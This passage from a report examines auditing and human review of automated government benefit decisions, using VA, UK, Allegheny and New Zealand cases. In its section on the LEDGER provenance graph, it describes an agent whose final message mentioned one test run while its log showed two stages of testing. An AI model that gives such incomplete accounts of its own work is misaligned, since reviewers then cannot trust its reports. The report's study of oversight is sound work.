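The most substantial disagreement was over the checklists. The agency accepted that it should improve the one for automated claims but said the two would never be identical, because the manual one covers human variation that does not exist in rule-based software. This argument has some merit. If every letter uses the same template, checking its fixed wording a hundred times is a waste. The agency still has to check that wording properly each time someone changes it. Other parts of the process, including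 the reading of scanned certificates, do vary between cases and need continued sampling. The inspectors asked only for checklists that would detect a breach of the law in either kind of case, not for identical ones.

The VA Office of Inspector General closed its checklist recommendation on 8 July 2026, but its main recommendation, to make the decisions and letters comply with the law, was still open. The agency had planned to move to a new platform in April 2026 and correct the letters afterwards, with a target of 31 October.

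### The principle against end-to-end automation

An audit can also compare how an agency decides cases with what it has told legislators. *117th Congress Public Law 168*, the 2022 PACT Act, required the Department of Veterans Affairs to submit a five-year plan for modernising its benefits software. The plan had to describe how the department would incorporate nine principles. One is that automation "should not be end-to-end or lack intermediation". Others are that employees should continue to decide whether to approve claims and that automation should not reduce the department's duty to notify claimants.

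The survivors' software grants claims with no human involvement, but the department didn't disclose this in the plan it submitted in 2023 or in the 2024 supplement. Other parts of the department could easily have given Congress a different impression. For instance, an official in its separate benefits automation office told GovCIO Media that the office did no end-to-end automation.

The agency's defence rests on an opinion from the department's lawyers, dated a week before the PACT Act became law. They called the principles aspirational, noted the repeated use of "should", and concluded that the Act would not prevent the department from paying certain survivors automatically. The agency also pointed out that it had been granting one type of survivors' benefit this way since 2014, under a process that Congress later wrote into law.

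This is a reasonable reading of the Act's wording, but it answers the inspectors' complaint less well. The Act requires a description of how the department will apply the principles. If the plan omits an existing end-to-end system, Congress can't learn from it how the department reconciles that system with the principles. The inspectors recommended only that the agency consult the department's lawyers again and correct the plan if necessary, and they closed this recommendation in July 2026 too.

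### Burial benefits: what an 83% error rate contained

VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025) examined related software that handles payments towards a veteran's burial, grave and transport to the burial site. The agency credits automation with helping to cut the average processing time for burial claims from 75 days in 2019 to 38 in June 2023, but the inspectors did not verify these figures.

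The inspectors reviewed 150 random claims in which the file contained a funeral bill and the claimant was eligible for some benefit. They found an error in 124, and estimated that 10,300 of about 12,500 such claims (83%) contained one. The software had handled 90% of burial allowances and 95% of grave allowances correctly. Most of the errors concerned transport costs:

| Error | Estimated claims | Share of all claims | Effect on the claimant |
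|---|---|---|---|
| Software refused transport costs that staff should have considered | 4,000 | 32% | Late payment, because the agency had corrected these before the inspectors looked |
| Agency never paid transport costs that were due | 1,300 | 11% | Underpayments of about $743,000 in total |
| Letter contained no decision on transport costs | 4,700 | 38% | No notice of the outcome, and nothing specific to challenge |

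Some claims had more than one error. In about 2,900 of those with no decision in the letter, the claimant had said they were not responsible for transport costs. Their letters should have contained a formal refusal, and many of them were probably owed nothing for transport.

Only 16% of claims, about 2,000, resulted in an underpayment. WHQR attributes this figure to premature refusals, but the agency had already corrected those cases.

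The most common errors were not the most expensive. Underpayments came to about $1.9 million, including $743,000 in unpaid transport costs. The remaining $1.2 million or so presumably came from burial and grave allowances, which the software usually got right. The inspectors did not pursue the burial errors because these had several causes and might not indicate a systemic problem. An agency that ranked faults only by frequency would focus on the letters and could overlook most of the underpaid money.

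In about 900 other claims, the inspectors and the agency could not agree whether there was an error. The claimant had ticked "no" to the question about transport costs but enclosed a funeral bill that included them. One part of the agency's manual allowed staff to treat the bill as a claim, while another required them to refuse. The software could not read the bill, so it relied on the form. The agency at first rejected the inspectors' view, then issued guidance that supported it, and rewrote the manual in April 2025. The inspectors listed the $476,000 involved separately, as a potential underpayment, because an auditor cannot classify an error until the rule is settled.

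This review and the review of survivors' grants both found alarming rates, but the harms differ. Almost every survivor's decision had defective paperwork, but the payment was usually right. The burial software left about one claimant in six with less than they were owed. A manager could not tell from the 83% and 98% rates which system to repair first.

### From one error to every affected case

To find the cause of an error, an auditor can run the same case through different versions of the software. For *VBA's Special Monthly Compensation Calculator* (2025), VA OIG inspectors entered the same combinations of disabilities into an older and a new calculator, both of which work out additional payments for severe disabilities. The older calculator was right every time, while the new one made errors across a wide range of combinations. Because the inputs were identical, the fault had to be in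 the new calculator rather than the medical records. Software is not always responsible, however. In the blood-pressure claims that VA OIG reviewed in 2023, the main cause of errors was guidance to staff.

Auditors could date the cause of the premature refusals of transport costs. A law passed in January 2021 extended these payments to many more families from 5 January 2023. The agency knew that the law affected transport costs and had requested a software update in August 2022, but neither the agency nor the department's lawyers had noticed how far eligibility had widened. The lawyers noticed in March 2023. That month's quality check found errors in 9 of 45 claims, and later checks kept finding them. The software did not start sending these claims to staff until August 2023.

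Those dates allowed the agency to identify about 5,600 claims in which the software might have wrongly refused transport costs between 5 January and the August update. Staff finished reviewing them all in February 2024. One widow or widower whom the software had refused in June 2023 received $655 that September.

A sample could not have identified all the wrong payments. The inspectors reviewed 160 survivors' cases, about 2% of the population, so they could expect to find about 2% of the wrong payments. They found nine of an estimated 418. If the agency corrected only those nine, about 409 would remain, and the software would keep making more until someone changed the rule. To find the pulmonary hypertension errors, the agency could search for every automated grant where the veteran died of pulmonary hypertension, the service-related condition was ordinary hypertension, and the file contained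 no medical opinion. Staff would still have to read each match, since some families might qualify for another reason.

A search can miss cases too. On 5 June 2023, the software paid a veteran's child a burial allowance but not the $495 in transport costs shown on the funeral bill. The claim fell within the dates of the agency's search, but the child did not receive the money until January 2025, after the inspectors pointed out the error. The child had left the transport question blank, so the search may not have selected the claim, or an employee may have overlooked the bill.

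It is therefore worth checking a random sample of the cases that a search leaves out. If a sample of 299 contains no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the left-out cases are wrong, though that could still be almost 80 people if the search left out 8,000 cases.

When a language model misreads documents, the agency may have no rule or date it can use to search for the errors. Daniel Marsh's council could instead have a second model read every stored payslip, then ask staff to check the ones where the two models disagree. Both models may make the same mistake on a badly scanned page, so the council should also have staff check a sample of the payslips where they agree.

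Finding an error does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. The burial team's quality reports noted in October 2022, and again a year later, that decisions were missing from letters. By December 2024 this had still not been corrected. Each quarter, the team had to compete with other benefit programmes for the time of the department's programmers. An audit report should therefore name an owner and a deadline for each fault and state how many people it affects each month.

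### Graphs that link a conclusion to its evidence

An auditor takes longer to redo a case when the software worked as an agent, opening dozens of records and running several tools before reaching a result. The execution log lists every action in order, but the auditor has to work out which ones mattered. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) proposes a program that runs alongside an agent and turns its log into a graph. Each point on the graph is an action, a document or a conclusion, and each link has a label, such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" or "supports". The auditor starts from a conclusion and follows the links back to the original records.

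For Daniel's claim, the conclusion "earns £150 a week" would link to the figures the model extracted, and those would link to the payslip. If N. Shah had compared the figures with the payslip, a "checked by" link would lead to that comparison. Without that link, an auditor would know to start with those figures.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated the program on two tasks, analyzing air-quality data and adding to a software library. In the second task, the agent mentioned one successful test run in its final message. But the graph showed that the agent had tested its work in two stages, and that the later tests covered a fault it had noticed only after the earlier ones passed. A reviewer could therefore see which test covered which part of the work.

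Both tasks differ greatly from casework, where the evidence includes contradictory letters and the conclusion may depend on a legal judgement. The demonstrations also did not measure whether the graph helped reviewers find more errors or find them faster.

Only the bottom layer of the graph, the captured records, comes from a fixed procedure. A language model groups those records and draws the links between them, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the results can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. A "supports" link between Daniel's payslip and his award would show that the model linked the two, but not that the figure was based on the payslip. The program keeps the original records one click away for this reason, and an auditor should open them before relying on a link.

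An inspectorate could test the idea cheaply on old cases whose errors it has already identified. Half of its reviewers would work from the graph and the records, and half from the records alone. The inspectorate could then compare how many known errors each group found and how long they took, and count how often a wrong link in the graph led a reviewer to approve a bad decision.

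## When a caseworker's review catches errors

An audit finds errors after they have affected people. A caseworker who checks the software's output before a decision takes effect can stop some of these errors, and data protection law relies heavily on that check. Studies disagree about how well it works, partly because the reviewers in them had very different amounts of evidence.

### What the law asks for

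Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. Britain kept this article after leaving the EU but has now replaced it with Articles 22A–22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and turned a general prohibition into permission with safeguards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so an office that decides disability claims has less freedom to automate than one that decides housing benefit.

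ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens during the decision, from human intervention, which happens afterwards. If N. Shah, the caseworker on Daniel Marsh's claim, can change the award before the council issues it, the decision is not solely automated. If the software decides alone, Daniel can ask for a person to review the result, and that person must be able to change it.

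ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), still a draft, sets out the regulator's tests for meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, have the authority to change it, take the relevant data into account, and have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. These tests apply to every decision, so spot checks do not count as involvement in the decisions that nobody checked. Designing the system or typing in its data does not count either. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part.

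For Daniel's claim, Shah would need to see the payslip as well as the extracted figure, know that the model sometimes confuses pay periods, and be free to correct the award. Shah would also need enough time, which the ICO's list does not mention.

The draft is less clear about fixed-rule software. The ICO treats an automatic benefit assessment based on profiling as a solely automated decision. But it also says that a system isn't making a decision when it applies a simple rule that a human has set, such as which payment cards a business accepts. A program that applied a faulty earnings rule to thousands of claims might therefore fall outside the provisions, although Robodebt showed how much harm such a rule can do.

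The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A statutory code of practice will follow the guidance. In *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects that courts will have to take the code into account, which they don't have to do with ordinary guidance.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The agency using the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not yet apply to benefit and asylum systems.

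### A reviewer who took under five minutes

A review can achieve little when the reviewer has authority and access to the evidence but hardly looks at it, as happened in an American case that did not involve AI. At the Philadelphia office of the Veterans Benefits Administration, a senior representative made the final check on disability decisions that colleagues had prepared. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) found that this representative authorised about 85,300 claims in three years, 19 times the national average for the job. The representative spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each claim, compared with 21.1 minutes for other senior representatives.

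The inspectors sampled 32 of about 15,600 decisions that the employee had authorised in the first half of 2024, and found errors in 27. Some errors were only procedural, but the inspectors estimated that the 15,600 decisions included at least $2.2 million in improper payments. In two of the sampled cases, staff had failed to decide on a disability that the veteran had claimed. Opening the application would have revealed the omission. The employee opened about 17,700 documents in those six months, only 28 of which were applications, and authorised about 300 of the decisions without opening any documents.

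Completed claims counted towards the office director's performance rating and sometimes towards a bonus. In the 2024 fiscal year, the office completed 67,151 claims, just above the 66,900 or so needed for the top rating. This employee completed 22,530 of them. Without those, the office would have missed even its basic goal of about 62,000, unless colleagues had made up the difference.

In October 2023, the district director told the head of the office that nobody could physically authorise so many claims and do the job properly. The office defended the employee but set a limit of eight to ten claims an hour, which still allowed only six to eight minutes for each. One manager wrote that it would take four people to do this employee's work.

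The targets gave managers a strong reason to tolerate the quick reviews, though these facts do not prove that the targets caused them. The inspectors sampled only this employee's decisions, so the figures cannot show how many more errors a 21-minute review would have caught. Routine quality checks had covered about three cases a month, less than 1% of the employee's work, and the employee had met the accuracy standard every year. An agency that adds software and raises its targets to match could easily create the same pressure.

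### Green's case against relying on review

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that the problem goes well beyond hurried staff. Of the 41 policies he examined from around the world, 20 restricted decisions made solely by automated systems, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required human input to be meaningful. He found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies expects of them.

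People often follow bad recommendations and reject good ones. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have tended to make the opposite mistake, often detaining defendants whom a risk tool recommended for release.

Green also doubts the usual remedies. Most officials in high-stakes settings are already free to disagree with the software. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. An agency buys software because it outperforms staff in some respect, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, which can be harder than doing the original work.

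Green's second objection is that a policy of human oversight helps leaders avoid responsibility for the systems they choose. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his face. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the leaders who chose the system bore more responsibility than the officers who used it.

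He proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it for high-stakes decisions. They would first ask whether the use is acceptable, then how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests. A decision that needs little discretion could rely mainly on a well-tested algorithm, while a decision that needs a lot should stay with people if the algorithm is untrustworthy. For cases in between, the agency would need experimental evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would preferably run the experiments with ordinary volunteers first and then with practitioners, and it would keep monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the justification. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology.

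The proposal puts responsibility on the people who choose the system, and it would have suited HMRC's child benefit scheme, where officials removed a payroll check without formally assessing the risk. But it makes human decisions the default, and these can also be poor, as Tuckett's inspection of asylum casework showed. An agency should have to show that its software improves on current practice, but it should also measure how bad that practice is.

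Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court, and no document in the file can show whether those are right. Daniel's earnings are on his payslip, so a caseworker has a better chance of catching a misreading than a judge has of catching a bad forecast, provided the caseworker looks at it.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Green acknowledges one study in which staff overrode many of a tool's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a statistical tool has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. It marks some high-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

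For a time, a technical fault recorded some of the data as zeros, so staff saw wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done.

Staff investigated 66% of all the cases the tool had marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They rejected the other 43% of the mistaken instructions, even though they needed approval to do so.

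Staff were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range. Scores that were too high are the closer comparison for a benefits office, because a false fraud flag also exposes people to an investigation they should not face.

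The recalculated score is still only the model's estimate, so workers who departed from the displayed score were not necessarily right. Workers who ignored the tool would also have seemed to correct its errors. But staff did respond to the tool, investigating 71% of the highest-risk cases after its introduction, up from 58% before.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. Staff could still consult the call and the underlying records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, a skill that later hires might lack. Both reasons fit Green's argument better than they first appear to, because these workers were making their own assessment from separate evidence rather than inspecting an algorithm.

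Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) later observed and interviewed 13 call screeners and supervisors at the same agency for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. Staff drew on details of a family's situation that the tool did not capture. But their reliance on the score also depended on organisational pressure, and a formal power to disagree is less useful if staff expect trouble for using it.

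### An experiment with correct and incorrect suggestions

Between May and July 2025, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions each about California's food-assistance rules (*LLMs in social services*, 2026). Thirty-one caseworkers answered without suggestions, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance so that between 53% and 100% were correct, depending on the participant.

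The suggestions helped overall. Caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly on their own and 70% with suggestions, or 76% when at least 96% of the suggestions were right. But a wrong suggestion did a lot of damage, as the results for 35 questions that sometimes came with one show:

| Difficulty | Correct answers with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With an incorrect suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
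| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Most caseworkers answered easy questions correctly without the chatbot, but fewer did when it suggested a wrong answer. There were only four such questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, practically zero. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and their agreement did not change noticeably with the chatbot's quality, so they also rejected good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got 35% of the hard questions wrong. They did not save time either, taking a median of about 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without.

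These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. The questions were deliberately hard, and Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to look anything up. An eligibility officer with the manual and the file open should do better, though the experiment cannot show by how much. The contrast with Allegheny County, where hotline workers could consult the records instead of relying on memory, suggests that access to evidence matters a great deal.

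Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports a 40% benefit from the chatbot in what appears to be the same trial. The 40% is presumably relative, since the rise from 49% to 70% is 21 percentage points. In a separate 14-week pilot, caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time.

### How many errors remain after review

Suppose a system errs in 5% of cases. Reviewers catch 40% of its errors but wrongly overturn 1% of its correct outputs:

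final error rate = 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0395, or 3.95%

In 10,000 cases, the system makes 500 errors. Reviewers correct 200 of these and miss 300, but they also add 95 new errors by changing correct results. This leaves 395 errors, so review reduces the total by only about a fifth.

| System's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 3.95% |
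| 5% | 80% | 1% | 1.95% |
| 5% | 40% | 3% | 5.85% |
| 1% | 40% | 1% | 1.59% |
| 20% | 40% | 1% | 12.80% |

In the third and fourth rows, review makes the results worse. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors and overturns 1% of correct outputs adds more errors than they remove once the system's own error rate falls below about 2.4%. A council that buys a more accurate model may therefore need to change how staff review its outputs. In the last row, the system makes so many errors that the results are still poor after a reviewer catches 40% of them.

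If each review takes five minutes, 10,000 reviews take 833 hours, or about eight hours for each of the 105 errors removed. Correcting a wrong asylum decision was assumed earlier to take ten hours, so the reviews would save slightly more staff time than they use. At 15 minutes each, they would use more time than they save unless the extra minutes helped staff catch enough additional errors, though they could still be worthwhile if the agency also counted the harm to claimants.

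### Cases that no reviewer sees

The calculation assumes that every case reaches a reviewer. When a model selects claims for investigation, caseworkers see only the ones it picks. They may make every final decision, but nobody reviews the selection.

Suppose two groups of 10,000 claimants each have errors in 5% of their claims. A model selects 1,000 claims from the first group and 200 from the second, and within each group it does no better than chance. Caseworkers then decide every selected claim correctly. They find 50 errors in the first group and 10 in the second, but they also investigate 950 people in the first group and 190 in the second whose claims have no errors. The other 940 errors are in claims that no caseworker reviewed.

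A caseworker could not tell from any single file that the model was selecting one group five times as often as another. HMRC's staff were in a similar position, because flight records had determined which families they looked at. To check the selection, an agency has to compare selection rates between groups and investigate a random sample of the claims the model did not select.

The legal position depends on what the selection does. The ICO gives automatically freezing a bank account as an example of a decision that can be significant. A model that suspends someone's benefit while staff investigate has a similar effect. If the model only adds a file to a caseworker's queue, the caseworker's later decision may be the one that counts in law.

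### Designing a better review

Several changes could raise the share of errors that reviewers catch, but the evidence for most of them is thin.

| Design | How it would work for Daniel's claim | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before recommendation | Shah reads the payslip and enters the pay period before seeing the model's answer | Experiments cited by Green suggest it can improve joint decisions | Uses up some of the time saved |
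| Links to source passages | Selecting "£600" opens the payslip at that line | Gosciak and colleagues propose it and are studying its effect on accuracy | Staff may trust a link without opening it |
| Seeded test errors | The council plants wrong pay periods in some test claims | It would measure the catch rate directly, but its effect on benefit caseworkers is untested | Staff may learn to recognise the tests |
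| Protected time | Targets allow enough minutes to open every document that matters | The Philadelphia case supports it indirectly | Fewer claims per day |
| Monitored override rates | The council tracks how often staff change the model's figures | Green recommends it, partly to look for racial disparities | The rate does not show whether the changes were right |

Showing the evidence first is the most promising option for facts that a document can settle, because it gives caseworkers the advantage that Allegheny's workers had. Shah need not redo the whole claim, only enter the total and the pay period independently. That takes a few seconds, and these are the two figures most likely to cause a large error. Source links take less effort and would have helped with the Home Office's asylum summaries, which lacked them. But earlier research cited by Gosciak and colleagues found that citations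 increase people's trust, which is a benefit only if the cited passage supports the answer.

Planting errors in cases is the most direct way to measure how well review works. If staff catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 28% and 54%. If they catch 80 of 200, the range narrows to between 33% and 47%. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, and the system must block them before they can affect a payment. The council should tell staff that tests take place and use the results to improve the process, because punishing individuals would encourage staff to try to spot the tests.

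Override rates are easy to collect but can mislead because they don't show whether the changes were right. In the example above, reviewers changed 295 of 10,000 outputs, and 200 of the changes were right. Reviewers at another office might also change 295 outputs but fix only 50 errors and introduce 245 new ones. Both offices would report an override rate of 2.95%, but the second would have a final error rate of 6.95%, worse than the software alone. A council should therefore have someone else re-decide a sample of the overrides and a sample of the outputs that staff accepted. An override rate close to zero is still a useful warning if the council knows that the model makes mistakes.

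The process should also make disagreeing with the tool as easy as agreeing. Allegheny's staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory investigation but not to accept one, which gives a tired worker a reason to follow the tool's recommendation. A council could ask caseworkers to explain their decision in one sentence whether they agree or disagree with the tool, at least before an adverse action.

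The council could also review fewer claims more carefully. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 claims have illegible or conflicting documents, and that these contain 350 of the 500 errors. If staff spend 15 minutes on each of the 2,000, catch 80% of the errors and overturn 1% of the correct outputs, about 237 errors will remain across all the claims, compared with 395 after five-minute reviews of every claim. The longer reviews would also take less staff time in total, 500 hours instead of 833. This result depends on the longer reviews catching twice the share of errors that five-minute reviews catch, which the council would have to test.

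The other 8,000 decisions would then have no human involvement. British law now allows this in many cases, but the council would have to let Daniel and the other claimants obtain human intervention. It would also need to sample those decisions regularly, because they would contain 150 of the errors.

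## Handing cases to people when the system fails

If sampling shows that the software makes far more errors than expected, the agency has to stop it and give its cases to staff, because correcting the errors one at a time is not enough. This human fallback depends on staff with the time, skill and legal power to decide the cases, and the agency has to arrange all three while the software still works.

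### How failures show themselves

| Failure | What staff notice | Example | What the agency has to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | No output, and a growing queue | The payslip reader goes offline for a day | Nothing, because the software has already stopped |
| Silent error | Output that looks normal | The reader takes a four-week payslip for a two-week one | Every decision that uses the reader |
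| Bad incoming data | More mismatches from one source | HMRC's flight records, which omitted ferry crossings | Adverse actions based on that source |
| Law change not yet coded | The old rule, applied correctly | Transport costs for American veterans' burials in 2023 | Decisions under the changed rule, from the day it takes effect |
| Case outside the design | Repeated rejections, or a case forced into the wrong category | An applicant with no bank account | Automatic refusals of such cases |
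| Supplier withdraws or changes a model | The service ends, or results shift after an update | Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 | Use of any replacement that the agency has not tested |

An outage is the easiest failure to notice, and it mostly causes delay. In the other failures, the software may keep issuing decisions until somebody chooses to stop it. A continuity plan that covers only outages therefore omits the failures that can do damage for months.

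A change in the law can also halt a service. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, a monthly payment to people with little or no income, moved to a different Act in April 2022. allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa* reports that the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) processed no new applications while it set up a new system. Everyone had to reapply, and payments began only in mid-June, because SASSA first had to buy banking services for its new income checks.

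### When a supplier withdraws a model

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users of both models at once. Its other models stayed available.

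Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days later. Access returned the next day on Anthropic's own services, but customers of three cloud platforms waited longer. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also reports the return.

Fable 5 had been available for only three days when it became unavailable, so few public bodies had probably built casework on it. But the episode shows how little warning an agency might get. A contract that promised 90 days' notice would not have helped, because the government's order took effect immediately. Agencies outside the United States have more reason to worry, since the order concerned foreign nationals.

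The quickest fallback would have been an older Anthropic model. An agency could have switched safely only if it had already tested that model on its own files, because two models may misread different payslips. This plan would fail if the supplier lost all its models at once. An open-weight model run on the agency's own computers avoids that risk, as do staff who can read payslips.

When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had also added a new safety classifier, a smaller program that blocks certain cybersecurity requests. When it blocks one, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests, particularly in programming. Benefit files seldom resemble computer attacks, so the effect on casework would probably be small, but some answers could come from a model that the agency never tested. The agency should treat a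 returning model as a new version and record in the execution log which model produced each answer.

### New Zealand's suspended benefits

New Zealand's failure in 2026 had more to do with people and deadlines than with advanced software. The Mandatory Reviews Act 2025 requires about 330,000 people a year to confirm their circumstances to the Ministry of Social Development, which began these checks in March. If someone does not reply in time, the ministry suspends their payment.

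MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) describes two faults. The law should have exempted pensioners' and veterans' Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating costs, but the ministry had left out the necessary clause. That affected 16,270 people. Separately, staff fell so far behind that the ministry suspended people who had sent in their forms:

| Payment suspended because of the backlog | People | Average arrears |
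|---|---|---|
| Main benefit | 2,460 | NZ$390 |
| Supplementary assistance, such as help with housing costs | 11,990 | NZ$140 |

If nobody appears in both rows, that is about one person for every ten of the 137,000 reviews the ministry had done by September. Some people had their payments restored before the next one was due, so they lost no money.

The ministry had expected a third of the people who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80% did. If, for example, a form with no changes takes five minutes and a form with changes takes 30, the average form would take 25 minutes instead of the expected 13, and the same number of forms would need nearly twice as many staff. The ministry also received fewer online replies than it had expected.

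The software then added to staff's work. Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m* reports that automatic emails warning people their payments would stop led more of them to contact staff who were already behind. An IT update also disrupted the notifications telling people they had a letter to read.

Politicians and unions disagreed about the cause. The Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits* quotes the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, defending automated decisions and mandatory reviews as a way to free staff for people with complex needs. *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), from the Public Service Association union, blames staff cuts and warns that more automation would make things worse, but it also describes the law change as "processed by real people". The ministry blames its own forecast. The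 union's and the ministry's explanations are compatible, because a wrong forecast does more damage in an office with no spare staff.

Whoever was right, the suspension date kept approaching while completed forms went unread. In an earlier version of the process, staff could extend the 25-working-day deadline in exceptional circumstances (MSD, 2024). If the new law allowed it, the ministry could have extended the deadline for every form it had received but not read, so that nobody who replied on time lost a payment because of the backlog.

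### A fallback procedure, step by step

A trigger starts the procedure. Staff then stop the software, freeze the cases in progress, transfer the files, and decide the cases by hand, starting with the most urgent. They test the software before restarting it, and then correct past decisions.

Suppose that on Monday 7 September, the supplier updates the payslip reader that Daniel Marsh's council uses. The new version misreads some four-week payslips as two-week ones, which doubles people's apparent pay. The council makes 200 automated decisions a day.

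On an ordinary day, about 3% of these decisions, or six, cut someone's award by more than half. The council has set its alarm at 15, which the daily count would reach by chance about once in three and a half years, and Monday's count is 17.

An alarm like this would have missed New Zealand's Winter Energy Payment error, because the ministry's system was applying the law as written. An employee raised the problem on 30 April. For three months, staff and clients who asked were told that the system was working as intended, and senior leaders did not learn of the problem until 13 August. The council therefore needs a second trigger, such as five similar questions from claimants or staff in a week, that sends the matter to a senior manager even if the software is working as designed.

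Monday's alarm goes to a named manager, who has a deputy for holidays and written authority to stop the software without asking the supplier or a committee. She stops it on Tuesday morning, before anyone has proved a fault. Stopping for a false alarm would make 200 people wait a day longer, but leaving a real fault running would wrongly cut about 11 more awards each day. She can limit the stop to claims that contain a payslip.

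Staff then freeze claims partway through processing. They hold back unsent letters, cancel suspensions the software has scheduled, and pause claimants' deadlines. They also switch off automatic warnings so that people do not ring about suspensions the council is trying to prevent.

Each frozen claim goes to a caseworker with the original documents, the extracted figures, the rule trace, the execution log and a note identifying the suspect step. The rule trace is still useful because the arithmetic is probably sound, and the caseworker may only need to correct the pay period and rerun the calculation. The council keeps a nightly copy of open files outside the supplier's system in case an outage makes the files there unavailable.

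The manager then ranks the claims by how much hardship a delay would cause. Someone with no other income, or with an eviction date, comes before someone waiting for a small increase. Staff should look for these facts in the files, because the people in the most trouble may be the least able to phone.

N. Shah, the caseworker, decides each claim from the documents. Shah needs legal authority to make the decision and to replace any decision the software has already issued. If Shah can only approve what the software recommends, the council cannot use this step.

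Before restarting the software, the council tests the repaired version on the payslips that the earlier version misread, a fixed set with known answers, and 299 new payslips that staff also read. Testing 299 new payslips gives a 95% chance of catching an error that affects 1% of payslips. None of the test results affects an award. The manager who stopped the software decides when to restart it.

Finally, the council finds every award that used the faulty version, recalculates it and pays what it owes, including to people who never complained. New Zealand did this well once its leaders knew about the problem with the Winter Energy Payment. Work and Income's *Winter Energy Payment update* told people they did not need to do anything, and the ministry restarted and backdated the payments within days. It paid no compensation, because the law does not authorise any.

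The suspensions caused by the backlog were harder to trace. The Otago Daily Times article *People missed out on benefit payments after second MSD error* reports that the ministry could not at first count the people affected, because the information was in individual files. Staff later reviewed 51,000 files one by one. At ten minutes each, that would take 8,500 hours, or more than five years of one person's work. If the system had recorded the reason for each suspension and the date each form arrived, a search could have replaced most of the manual review.

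### How long a backlog lasts

The council's error affected a few hundred claims. In a larger agency, suppose that software decides 8,000 cases a month and staff decide 2,000. If the software is out of use for half a month, 4,000 cases are left waiting. Staff who could do 20% more than their normal work can clear 400 of these a month:

months to clear = (8,000 × 0.5) ÷ (2,000 × 0.20) = 10

The ten months run from the start of the outage, if staff begin on the backlog at once. The average person waits almost five months.

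After a simple outage, the agency may be able to clear the backlog in a day or two by running it through the restored software. The ten-month figure applies when staff have to decide the waiting cases themselves, for example because the fault involved misread documents or the repair has not yet passed its tests. If the software stayed out of use, staff would fall behind by another 7,600 cases a month.

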